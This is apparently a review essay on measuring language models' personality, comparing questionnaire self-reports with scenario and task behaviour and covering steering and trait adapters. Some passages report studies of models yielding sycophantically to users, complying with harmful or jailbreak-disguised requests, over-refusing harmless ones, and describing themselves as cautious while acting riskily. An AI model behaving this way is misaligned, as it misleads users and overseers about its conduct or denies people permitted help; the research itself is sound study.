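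| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.89 | 3.56 | 4.75 | 3.54 | 1.834 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.36 | 2.95 | 4.45 | 2.92 | 2.170 |

A small gap between questionnaire and scenario scores doesn't necessarily mean a model has self-knowledge. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap because most of its scores on both measures were close to 3. The models with the largest gaps describe themselves as almost perfectly calm and careful. More than half of GLM-5's gap comes from neuroticism.

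The conversion probably exaggerates the gaps of such models. If the judge gives its top rating to 20% of responses, each of those responses receives the average questionnaire score of the top 20% of people, which might be 4.3. A model that rates itself 4.97 for conscientiousness would then get a decision score of only 4.3, even if it made the most conscientious decision every time. The two scores also differ slightly in what they measure, because each questionnaire score combines three facets, while the decision scores for every trait except neuroticism use two.

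### Making the two scores match

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap with a method called the Chain of Cognitive Alignment, which makes the model answer three questions before each decision: what its personality traits are, which of them matter in the situation, and how it should act to stay consistent with them. The average gap across 13 models fell from 1.130 to 0.892. The gap shrank in 12 of the models and grew by a quarter in the other, Qwen3 8B.

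Each comparison used a single run, and the starting values varied a lot. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap was 0.749 in the main experiment but 1.856 when measured before the remedy, and the difference between these two values is much larger than the remedy's effect. In another test, on seven models, just reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap by 0.330 on average, compared with 0.416 for the full procedure.

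Even a dependable remedy would not show that the questionnaire was originally accurate, because the remedy makes the model use its self-description as an instruction. Something similar happened less deliberately when the researchers put the questionnaire and the decisions in the same conversation. The average gap for seven models fell from 0.890 to 0.419, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.834 to 0.350. The model could see its earlier answers and perhaps guess what was being tested. Researchers who want to know whether two measures agree therefore have to collect them in separate conversations, as the main experiment did.

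The same difference between describing a trait and acting on it appears with persona prompts. When Yang and colleagues told 14 models to be high or low on a trait, 12 of them came closer to the requested level in their self-reports than in their decisions.

### Openness after instruction tuning

The two kinds of test can give opposite results on how instruction tuning affects a trait. On TRAIT, instruction-tuned models scored lower on openness than base models (56.3 against 67.8). *The Personality Illusion* reports the opposite for self-reports on the BFI, with instruction-tuned models scoring higher.

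Differences between the models tested could explain some of this. Lee and colleagues' tuned group included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, whose base versions were not in the other group, while Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B appeared only as base models. They report that openness fell by 8.2 points from Llama 2 7B to Tulu 2, the one closely matched pair, which is about 70% of the difference between the groups. The choice of models may therefore have somewhat enlarged the apparent effect on TRAIT. It is less likely to have created the effect, since openness also fell in the matched pair, but one pair is not enough to establish what usually happens.

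The two tests can disagree even on the same models. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on traits and values that reflect concern for others. With instruction tuning, questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the probability scores for the prepared replies rose in seven and fell in five. Giving TRAIT and the BFI to the same pairs of models would show whether openness shows the same pattern.

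The tests also measure different things. A BFI item on openness might describe the model as inventive or curious, and a well-trained assistant has good reason to agree. In TRAIT, the model advises a user on what to do, and an assistant with many ideas can still recommend the safe option to someone with a mortgage. But scenario measures don't always give lower openness scores. In ActTraitBench, nine of the 14 models scored higher on openness in their decisions than in their self-reports. Its openness tasks cover only curiosity and aesthetic sensitivity, and they involve low-risk choices such as giving up imaginary points for a more attractive cup.

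### Which measure is wrong

A low correlation shows that two measures can't both be accurate measures of the same thing, but not which one is at fault. Let *v<sub>Q</sub>* be the correlation between the questionnaire and the true trait, and *v<sub>S</sub>* the same for the scenario measure. If their errors are unrelated, the two measures correlate

$$r_{QS} = v_Q \, v_S$$

A correlation of .27 could come from an excellent questionnaire and a poor scenario measure (.9 × .3), from the reverse, or from two mediocre measures (.52 × .52). The correlation of .26 in Song and colleagues' study is consistent with all three explanations. In their title, they attribute the low correlation to the questionnaires, but the prepared replies also have enough weaknesses to produce it.

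A third measure can help to locate the fault. With three correlations, the same assumption gives an estimate for each measure. For self-reports it is

$$v_{\text{self}} = \sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{self,people}} \times r_{\text{self,judges}}}{r_{\text{people,judges}}}}$$

The averages from Contreras give √(.09 × .13/.51) = .15 for self-reports, .59 for people and .86 for judges, which suggests that the self-reports are the faulty measure. The calculation is only a rough guide because people and judges read replies to the same 20 requests, so their agreement includes anything peculiar to those requests and any shared preference for tidy formatting. For responsiveness alone, the formula gives the judges an impossible 1.32, which suggests that the errors are related or the correlations are too imprecise.

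Questionnaire and scenario scores don't agree perfectly in people, so we shouldn't expect them to in models. When 443 Chinese adults responded to GPT-4's scenarios, their questionnaire and scenario scores for the same facet correlated between .36 and .68. In Contreras' study, the correlation between statements and scenarios was −.067, far below that range.

Questionnaires and scenario measures can disagree without either being wrong, because they can describe different behaviour. A model may accurately report that it values caution in general, recommend a bold step to a particular user, and refuse to take that step itself when it has access to the user's bank account. Averaging scores from these three cases would hide the differences. To check whether a score is wrong, a researcher has to specify in advance which behaviour it should describe and then observe that behaviour.

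## Whether trait scores predict behaviour in other tasks

Developers mostly want trait scores so they can predict behaviour the test did not cover. For instance, a high agreeableness score would be useful if it predicted that a model would abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objected. To check this, a researcher needs a trait score, a separate task, and a prediction of how the score should relate to behaviour on that task.

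*The Personality Illusion* based its predictions on studies of people. The researchers gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (the ability to control impulses and pursue goals). Six of the models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. In separate conversations, the models then completed text versions of experiments on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion).

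### Predictions from human studies

The honesty experiment gives two scores, so there are five in all:

| Score | What the model does | Expected to raise it | Expected to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
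| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Overconfidence | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Inconsistency | Sees its own answer again and gives a second confidence rating | Neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, self-regulation |
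| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after the user argues for the opposite | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | Openness |

Human research gave no clear direction for neuroticism and risk-taking, or for conscientiousness and sycophancy. That leaves 28 predictions for each model.

Each model did every task 27 times under varied prompts and settings. For each model and task, the researchers then tested whether runs with higher trait scores also had higher task scores. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%.

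Of the associations between trait scores and tasks, 24% were significant, well above the roughly 5% expected if the two were unrelated. However, runs that share a system prompt resemble each other, which may have made significance too easy to reach. Even if the associations were real, nobody could have used the human studies to predict them. The share of significant associations in the expected direction was highest for agreeableness, at 75%, and lowest for neuroticism, at 30%. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy among the small models and significantly more among the large ones.

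Some of the tasks may also be poor tests of a trait. The card prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, which makes the task partly a calculation. If 31 cards earn 10 points each and one loses 250, a player who turns over *k* cards can expect 2.03*k* − 0.156*k*² points, which is highest at 6 or 7 cards. A model that calculates this will choose 6 or 7 regardless of its self-rated adventurousness.

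### The exception of Qwen3 235B

The small Llama and Qwen models matched the human predictions 43 to 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64% and GPT-4o 68%, but their margins of error included the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was the only model clearly above chance.

An accuracy of 82% means that 23 of the 28 predictions were correct. Coin flips would do that well about once in 2,200 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with 12 models to choose from. However, the predictions are not independent. In instruction-tuned models, self-regulation scores rise with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fall with neuroticism. If runs with high self-regulation happen to be less overconfident, several other predictions about overconfidence are likely to be correct too. The result was a good reason to retest the same model, which the group later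 did.

### Differences between runs and differences between models

The human studies compare different people, but most of these results come from comparing runs of one model. There is no strong reason to expect GPT-4o to give in more often in runs where it rates its agreeableness at 4.3 instead of 4.2. Instruction tuning also makes self-reports steadier, which leaves less variation to correlate with task scores. An agreeable model could still be more sycophantic than a blunt one, even if neither varied from run to run.

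A developer choosing between models needs to know whether differences in their trait scores predict differences in their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues note that differences between models in self-report correlate with differences in behaviour, and suggest using questionnaires to help select a model. Contreras, however, found almost no such correlation across 25 models. Estimates from so few models are rough. If 12 models show a correlation of .50 between trait and behaviour, the 95% interval runs from −.10 to .83, and with 25 models it runs from .13 to .75. Models from the same family are also similar to each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models.

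### An agreeable persona

A persona prompt changes a model's self-reported traits much more than chance variation between runs does. In *The Personality Illusion*, the researchers prompted the models to be agreeable, using three methods from earlier work, and measured agreeableness and sycophancy again. They report a coefficient of 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy.

The coefficients come from logistic regressions that estimate from a score whether the persona prompt was present, so they don't measure how far the prompt moved the score. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the prompt was present by *e*<sup>β</sup>, where β is the coefficient. This factor is *e*<sup>3.95</sup>, or about 52, for self-reported agreeableness and 1.03 for sycophancy. The questionnaire answers therefore strongly predict whether the persona prompt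 was present, while the model's behaviour in the dilemmas barely predicts it.

The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three prompting methods, so one method may have had a small effect. Similarly, a persona with high self-regulation was easy to detect in the questionnaires but not in risk-taking under any of the methods.

An agreeable character need not be sycophantic, since a kind person can still disagree warmly. The study the researchers cite for the link concerns agreeableness and understanding other people's minds, which is quite different from changing a moral judgment under pressure. The persona may also have changed the models' tone, which a yes-or-no answer cannot show.

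### How well traits predict behaviour in people

Broad traits predict single acts only weakly in people too, so chatbots' trait scores should not be expected to do better. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a long-standing finding that correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed .20. At .20, the trait accounts for 4% of the variance in the behaviour.

This objection explains why so few associations were significant, but not why their directions were so random. If the true correlation were .20 in every case and each model had 27 independent runs, about 84% of the associations would have the expected direction. Only 17% would be significant, but nearly all of those would have the expected direction, whereas the researchers found that only 52% did. Qwen3 235B's 82% is what human-like correlations would produce. The other models' results would require correlations that are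 much weaker than in people or that differ in direction from task to task.

Traits are better at predicting averages. If a trait correlates *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts correlate ρ with one another, its correlation with their average is

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If *r* = .20 and the acts are correlated only through the trait, the correlation between any two acts, ρ, is .20² = .04. The trait's correlation with the average of 25 acts is then 1/√1.96, or about .71. A conscientiousness score may therefore be a weak predictor of whether someone answers a particular email today but a much better predictor of how reliably they answer email over a month.

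Yang and colleagues' human data partly confirm this. Correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from .21 to .54 for single decisions and from .38 to .56 for whole traits, combining two or three decisions each. The researchers' selection of tasks inflates both ranges. None of the tasks in *The Personality Illusion* combined different kinds of behaviour in this way.

### Questions about one specific behaviour

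If broad traits are too general to predict a specific behaviour, a researcher can ask the model about that behaviour directly. According to the Theory of Planned Behavior, from social psychology, people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over it, and intention then leads to action. Questionnaires based on the theory specify the action, its target, the setting and the time. People's intention scores on these questionnaires correlate at about .47 with their behaviour.

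Kocielnik and colleagues compared such questionnaires with the Big Five in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used the card task and tests of sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. For each task, they wrote two versions of the questionnaire, about opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version was about relying on independent judgment and the other was about deferring to others when uncertain. Neither version told the model to follow the policy.

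When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour, which is close to the human figure. This average excludes implicit bias, which the researchers had expected the theory not to predict because the theory covers only deliberate behaviour. Including implicit bias lowers the average to .25.

The Big Five did not predict behaviour. The researchers tested two traits per task in each model, 88 combinations in total. Only three were significant, fewer than chance alone would normally produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. For neuroticism and risk-taking, the average correlation was .02, with an interval from −.10 to .15. This rules out the modest correlation of .20 found in people, at least for variation within one model. The weakness of broad traits as predictors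 in humans therefore can't fully explain why the Big Five failed here.

### Why a shared conversation can create the link

The specific questions may have predicted behaviour better than the Big Five items, with a correlation of .40 against roughly zero, partly because they influenced how the model played. A set of statements about playing cautiously describes a strategy, and those statements and the model's ratings of them are still in the conversation when the game starts. A Big Five item such as "is talkative" doesn't suggest how to play cards.

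A questionnaire can produce the behaviour it appears to predict, an effect psychologists call priming. For example, a model with no settled tendency to defer to others might agree with statements about deferring and then defer, or agree with statements about thinking independently and then rely on its own judgment. Its ratings would match its behaviour in either case because the questionnaire produced both. In the study, models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it.

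The researchers repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, to distinguish priming from a lasting tendency. The last column below shows how closely a model's behaviour under the same settings matched between the single-conversation and separate-conversation versions.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
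|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy. The models' self-reports about sycophancy were still fairly similar across the two arrangements (.59), so the instability was in the behaviour. In Qwen3 235B, the correlation between the two sets of behaviour was −.96, so the settings with the most deference in one arrangement had the least in the other. A safety test that asked about sycophancy and measured it in the same conversation would greatly overstate how predictable the model is when a user just starts chatting.

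Most of the link between self-report and behaviour remained for honesty when behaviour was tested in a fresh conversation. Models that expressed a more favourable attitude to well-calibrated confidence also handled their confidence ratings in line with that attitude. This is the study's strongest evidence for self-report, though a few models account for much of it and the researchers call it provisional. The link for risk-taking was weak from the start, and its drop was not statistically significant.

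The implicit bias link also survived, but in the opposite direction, with more stereotyped sorting in runs where the model stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias. The researchers compare this with people who show a prejudice more when they try hard to suppress it, and suggest that safety training has changed models' statements about bias more than their learned associations.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive overall link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, which had followed the human predictions well in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14, so it showed no dependable link in this one, even with more specific questions.

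When the models played characters from 30 persona descriptions, their self-reports became more stable across conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But no model regained a positive link between self-reports and behaviour, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

### Steering self-report and behaviour from inside

Differences between the prompts could still explain any mismatch between trait scores and behaviour, since a questionnaire and a card game put a model in quite different states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* with steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers can add the same direction while the model answers a questionnaire and, in another conversation,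 while it plays a game.

The researchers steered four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played the card task and a balloon task, in which every pump increases the reward but may burst the balloon. They also answered the BFI-44, scored for a profile typical of risk-takers, and a questionnaire about willingness to take risks. The researchers counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effects of steering in random directions at the same strength.

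| Source of the direction | Effects on self-report | Effects on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people, or Big Five profiles | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Steering a model towards the personality of a risk-taker made it describe itself as one, but did not make it take more risk by turning over more cards, even when the steering was stronger. Instructions seemed to affect both the model's self-description and its behaviour, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues such as a preference for larger numbers. After the researchers removed those cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They could also combine two steering directions so that a model reported less appetite for risk while taking more risks.

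Scenario tests also have this problem, because a score based on behaviour can be specific to the task that produced it. A direction derived from a model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, although psychologists use both to measure risk-taking. This evidence covers only one kind of behaviour in four small models, but it rules out a poorly worded prompt as the whole explanation.

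*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports that steering had broader effects. Strengthening an internal feature related to neuroticism lowered a model's scores on SocialEval, a benchmark of social skills, including anger management, organisation, rule-following and information processing. This pattern fits what psychologists know about anxious people under stress, but it could also mean that the model became worse at everything. Comparisons with steering in random directions can help distinguish these explanations.

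### Adapters that raise or lower a trait

Developers can also change a trait by training. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes adapters for six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights that a developer can switch on, strengthen or reverse. In the full procedure, the researchers trained ten adapters per model, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait.

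The training starts with a short constitution, which says in the first person that the assistant is high on one trait and doesn't vary on the other four. A teacher model uses this constitution to write pairs of replies, one to prefer and one to avoid. The model trains on these pairs, then on its own reflections and conversations in character, so it learns both to act like someone with the trait and to describe itself that way.

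The researchers tested the adapters with TRAIT, which they regard as a measure of how a model identifies itself, and with LLM judges, which they used to measure how strongly a trait comes through in the model's writing. They had calibrated the judges against a panel with human validation. Each adapter changed its own trait more than the others, and the effect mostly grew with the adapter's strength. Two adapters together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. At moderate strength, the models did about as well as before on tests of general ability.

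The researchers then looked at behaviour that matters for safety:

| Behaviour | Model | Effect of the adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration over eight turns on an impossible problem | Gemma 3 27B | Rose with higher neuroticism and fell with lower neuroticism |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Rose with lower agreeableness |
| Compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past safety training | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell with higher agreeableness, and slightly with higher conscientiousness |
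| Refusal of harmless requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Rose with higher agreeableness and hardly changed with higher conscientiousness |

Combining higher agreeableness with higher conscientiousness reduced harmful compliance with little increase in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Neither adapter achieved this alone.

The opposite result for agreeableness would also have seemed to fit the trait. The constitution's definition of agreeableness includes trust and compliance, which might make a model do whatever a user asks, but also altruism, which might make it protect the people a request would harm. A prediction about harmful compliance would have to specify in advance which of these facets should have the stronger effect.

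### What the control adapter changes

The researchers also trained a control adapter by the same procedure, using a constitution that instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter affected several behaviours, including frustration in Gemma, although it should have changed very little. In one test, a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, and the model should stand by its answer. The control adapter had almost as large an effect as the high-agreeableness adapter on how often Llama 3.1 8B apologised for a mistake it hadn't made.

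Comparing a trait adapter only with the original model would therefore credit the trait with changes that come from the training procedure. Suppose the procedure itself changes a behaviour by *g*, and the trait by *t* in one direction or the other. The two adapters for a trait then have the effects

$$\Delta_{\text{high}} = g + t, \qquad \Delta_{\text{low}} = g - t$$

and half the difference between them gives *t*. If the high-agreeableness adapter raised false apologies by 30 percentage points and the low one by 20, the trait would be responsible for only 5 points and the procedure for 25. The calculation assumes that both adapters are equally strong and share the same side effects, which may not be true. Subtracting the control's effect has its own problem, because an instruction not to vary on any trait may itself push the model towards a bland middle.

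The frustration result holds up best against this objection. A side effect of the procedure should push frustration in the same direction with both neuroticism adapters, but the two adapters pushed it in opposite directions. Reversing the weights of the high-neuroticism adapter also had much the same effect as using the low-neuroticism one. These results are good evidence that the weight changes affect frustration in Gemma.

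### Training a trait and measuring one

The adapters show that training a model to be anxious makes it more frustrated. Even with a perfect control, this result would not show whether trait scores predict behaviour in unaltered models. To test that, a researcher would have to measure the neuroticism of many ordinary assistants, give them all the impossible problem, and check whether those with higher scores became more frustrated.

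A model's neuroticism score can easily fail to predict its frustration in other tasks. Ordinary assistants may all have similar neuroticism scores but differ in frustration for other reasons, such as how their developers trained them to handle repeated failure. Training on a description also links the behaviours that the description groups together. The facets of neuroticism include anger and vulnerability, so a teacher model that writes neurotic replies will probably write frustrated ones too, and the adapter may have learned frustration directly as part of the character. Anxiety and frustration may or may not go together in a model without that training.

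One method in *Persona Cartography* instead derives traits from variation in a model's own answers. The researchers collected 2,500 conversations of 15 turns between Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users of 25 types, who followed 100 scripts. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. Factor analysis of the answers gave four factors, which the researchers named tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what the model claims to know). The factors had alphas of .72 to .87 and reappeared only partly in other models.

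As a test, the researchers trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it. The first worked, but the second had a weaker and less precise effect, and both reduced epistemic caution. The four factors describe how one model's answers vary after different conversations. They don't yet show how models differ from each other, or whether a high initiative score predicts that a model will take the initiative in other tasks.

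### What a scenario score would have to predict

To count as a measure of a trait, a model's conscientiousness score on a scenario test should help predict how careful the model is in situations the test's author did not write. The new tasks might include a spreadsheet with a wrong total, a program with a test that fails only sometimes, and a travel plan with an impossible connection. The researcher would decide in advance what counts as careful, and run the tasks in fresh conversations with the assistant's default character. Checking whether the model found the wrong total is better than having the same LLM judge rate both the scenario replies and the new ones, because the two sets of ratings could correlate simply if the judge gives tidy lists higher ratings.

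The score must also predict more than general ability does. Capable models tend to choose the conscientious option in scenarios, and they also find more errors in spreadsheets. A researcher can estimate what remains with a partial correlation:

$$r_{xy \cdot a} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xa}\,r_{ya}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xa}^2)(1-r_{ya}^2)}}$$

If the scenario score (*x*) correlates .60 with a behaviour (*y*) such as finding errors, but both correlate .75 with ability (*a*), the partial correlation controlling for ability is only .09. The conscientiousness score should also predict performance on these tasks better than the extraversion score does. Otherwise it may only reflect a general tendency to give good answers.

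Several 2026 studies test parts of this question. Yost and colleagues found that scenario scores predicted results on two benchmarks, but the scores were for police officers that the models portrayed. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agent features carried over between tasks, among other criteria, and only about a quarter of the features passed.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether trait scores predict behaviour in other tasks, since they compared the same models' profiles across different kinds of request. A model's profiles correlated .76 on average, ranging from .37 to .97. The profiles for everyday advice and advice on tasks agreed best, at .89. By comparison, questionnaire scores for the same patterns of behaviour differed from the scenario scores by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of cases. The largest gap was for rash behaviour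 when upset, which models often attributed to themselves but showed much less in the scenarios.

The .76 correlation is encouraging but does not show that the scenarios measure differences between models. Suppose every assistant scores about 90 on responsibility and 10 on unethical risks, whatever the kind of request. Any model's advice profile would then correlate highly with any other model's task profile. A stricter analysis would take one pattern at a time, such as organisation, and check whether the models that score highest when giving advice also score highest when doing the task. With nine models, the result would be imprecise, and the same research team produced the options for both the advice and task scenarios. A convincing test would need several dozen models from different developers, and tasks written by people who had never seen the scenarios.

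## Whether the five human traits fit language models

A trait score can fail to predict a language model's behaviour because the test is poor or because the tendencies grouped under that trait don't occur together in models. People who are orderly also tend to be dutiful and hard-working, so one conscientiousness score can summarise all three tendencies. If these don't occur together in models, the score averages unrelated tendencies, and better test items or raters won't fix that.

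### How factor analysis finds a trait

Factor analysis starts with the correlations between items across respondents. Suppose many people and many models have answered four items, with these invented results:

| Items | Correlation across people | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| "Talkative" and "outgoing" | .49 | .49 |
| "Tidy" and "thorough" | .49 | .49 |
| Either of the first two and either of the last two | .10 | .47 |

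The method treats each answer as the sum of an unobserved factor's influence and a remainder:

$$x_j = \lambda_j W + \varepsilon_j$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the answer to item *j*, *W* is the respondent's level on the factor, and ε<sub>j</sub> is everything else that affects the answer. The loading λ<sub>j</sub> is the correlation between the item and the factor, provided the researcher has standardised both. If two items *a* and *b* belong to factors that correlate φ with each other, the items correlate

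$$r_{ab} = \lambda_a \lambda_b\,\varphi$$

For two items on the same factor, φ is 1, so loadings of .7 produce the .49 in the table. Across people, φ for the sociable and tidy items is .10/.49 = .20, so sociability and order are largely separate traits. Across models, φ is .47/.49 = .96, and one factor would describe all four items almost as well as two. Cronbach's alpha doesn't show this difference because it depends only on correlations within a scale, so it is .66 for both pairs in both groups.

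Factors describe how respondents differ, so they depend on who the respondents are. Models differ because of their training rather than the genes and life experiences that make people differ. If one company trains its assistant to be both friendly and thorough more than another company does, the two qualities will be correlated across models, even though they are only loosely related in people.

### Measurement invariance

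Before psychologists compare scores between countries or age groups, they check that the test works the same way in each group, a property they call measurement invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define it as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where *F* is the distribution of the answers *x*, *w* is the trait level and *v* is the group. Respondents with the same trait level should give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a person and a model are equally extraverted, but the model rates "is talkative" half a point higher because chatbots write long replies. The item then isn't invariant.

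Researchers test this in steps, requiring equal loadings in both groups, then equal intercepts (the answers expected at a given trait level), then equal residual variances. Comparing averages requires the first two steps. For instance, GPT-5's agreeableness score puts it near the 80th percentile of people only if the items have the same loadings and intercepts for people and models. Before taking these steps, researchers need to show that the same factor structure fits each group separately, which two early studies of language models did not establish.

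### Early failures to recover the human structure

Sühr and colleagues used the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI-44. Three models answered it while playing 100 characters with short biographies, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga. In human responses, the items form five blocks, each loading highly on its own factor. None of the models' responses showed this pattern, although GPT-4's partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

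The researchers also measured how well the expected structure fitted the answers. The table gives the comparative fit index (CFI), for which the usual minimum is .95, with each item in a separate prompt:

| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | .85 | .47 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 |

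GPT-4's alpha is higher than people's, even though the five-trait structure fits its answers worse than it fits theirs. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha is not evidence of reliability when the factor model fits this badly.

The human answers also fall below the minimum of .95, so the comparison with them matters more than whether the models reach it. When the researchers divided each trait into three facets, the fit improved to .90 for people but fell to .50 for GPT-4. The gap in the last column probably overstates the difference, however, because the human figure comes from another questionnaire with a far bigger sample, and 100 respondents are few for 60 items, which tends to lower the CFI. A low CFI also doesn't show that the problem is specific to human traits, since Contreras's five factors, drawn from models' own answers, reached only .53 on a strict test.

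In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models, at varying randomness settings and without assigning the models characters. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. Fitting the expected structure produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached no solution for GPT-4. In an analysis without a prescribed structure, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits.

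The same study shows that average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty. But runs with higher cruelty scores also had higher scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of .40, compared with −.33 in people), so the cruelty score probably didn't measure cruelty.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the traits may not exist in language models. Their design can't establish this, because the respondents were repeated runs of one model. If one person took a questionnaire 400 times, the answers would vary with mood and boredom, and there is no reason to expect that variation to produce the same factors as differences between people. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes a model is comparable to a population.

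Having a model play different characters makes its answers vary more, but the results then depend on how the characters are described. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as 150 people described in short biographies and 1,000 described mostly by demographics. With the biographies, the different trait scores correlated with one another much more strongly in both models than they do in people. But when Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people, it separated the factors too neatly.

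Language models have learned how human personality traits group together. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* analysed the probabilities that models assigned to adjectives describing people. Five factors corresponding to the Big Five explained 74.3% of the variance. But a model can learn from text which adjectives go together without having any of the traits. To find out whether the Big Five describe differences between models, researchers need many models as respondents.

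### The Big Five across 244 models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories for language models. They found that the original human items were not valid enough, but that items adapted for language models could be. For example, an item about enjoying large parties has no obvious meaning for a chatbot, while one about starting conversations might.

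The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The scores didn't separate into five factors, because four of the traits correlated at least .92 with one another and were in effect a single trait. Instruction-tuned models scored closer to the socially desirable end than their own base models did.

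This shift could explain some of the overlap between traits. If a sample includes both kinds of model, and tuning raises several scores at once, those scores will correlate. Suppose half the models are tuned, and tuning raises two otherwise unrelated traits by *d* standard deviations. Across the whole sample, the traits then correlate

$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

A rise of two standard deviations gives a correlation of .50, but a correlation of .92 would require a rise of almost seven, so the mixture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tuned models may also differ in how strongly their training favours the desirable answer, and response bias can add to the overlap if the scales are not balanced.

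Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality in language models, and that using them to compare or govern models is misleading. The same researchers had argued in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026) that models' answers to personality tests don't fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. The evidence from 244 models is strong for questionnaires but weaker for behaviour, because four traits could merge in models' descriptions of themselves and still be distinct in their behaviour.

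### Recognisable profiles in nine models

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found differences between nine commercial models on 19 of 20 questionnaire scales. Each model answered seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, five times in Chinese and five times in English. One questionnaire covered the Big Five, and the others covered topics such as moral values, social dominance and sadism.

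The researchers also trained classifiers to identify a model from its answers and tested them on a run not used in training. The classifiers named the right model 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Using only the pattern of unanswered items, they were right 67 to 78% of the time.

Overall, 13% of items went unanswered after up to five attempts each. The rate was 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Items on extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability went unanswered more than 20% of the time, while those on dominance and sadism did so less than 3.4% of the time. Some of these cases were refusals or formatting errors, but the pattern fits Zierahn and colleagues' finding that the original Big Five items suit language models poorly.

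### Why the two results are compatible

The choice of questionnaires explains part of the contrast. The models in Shao and colleagues' study differed most on dominance and opposition to equality, which the Big Five don't cover. But they differed next most on openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so the extra questionnaires can't explain the whole contrast.

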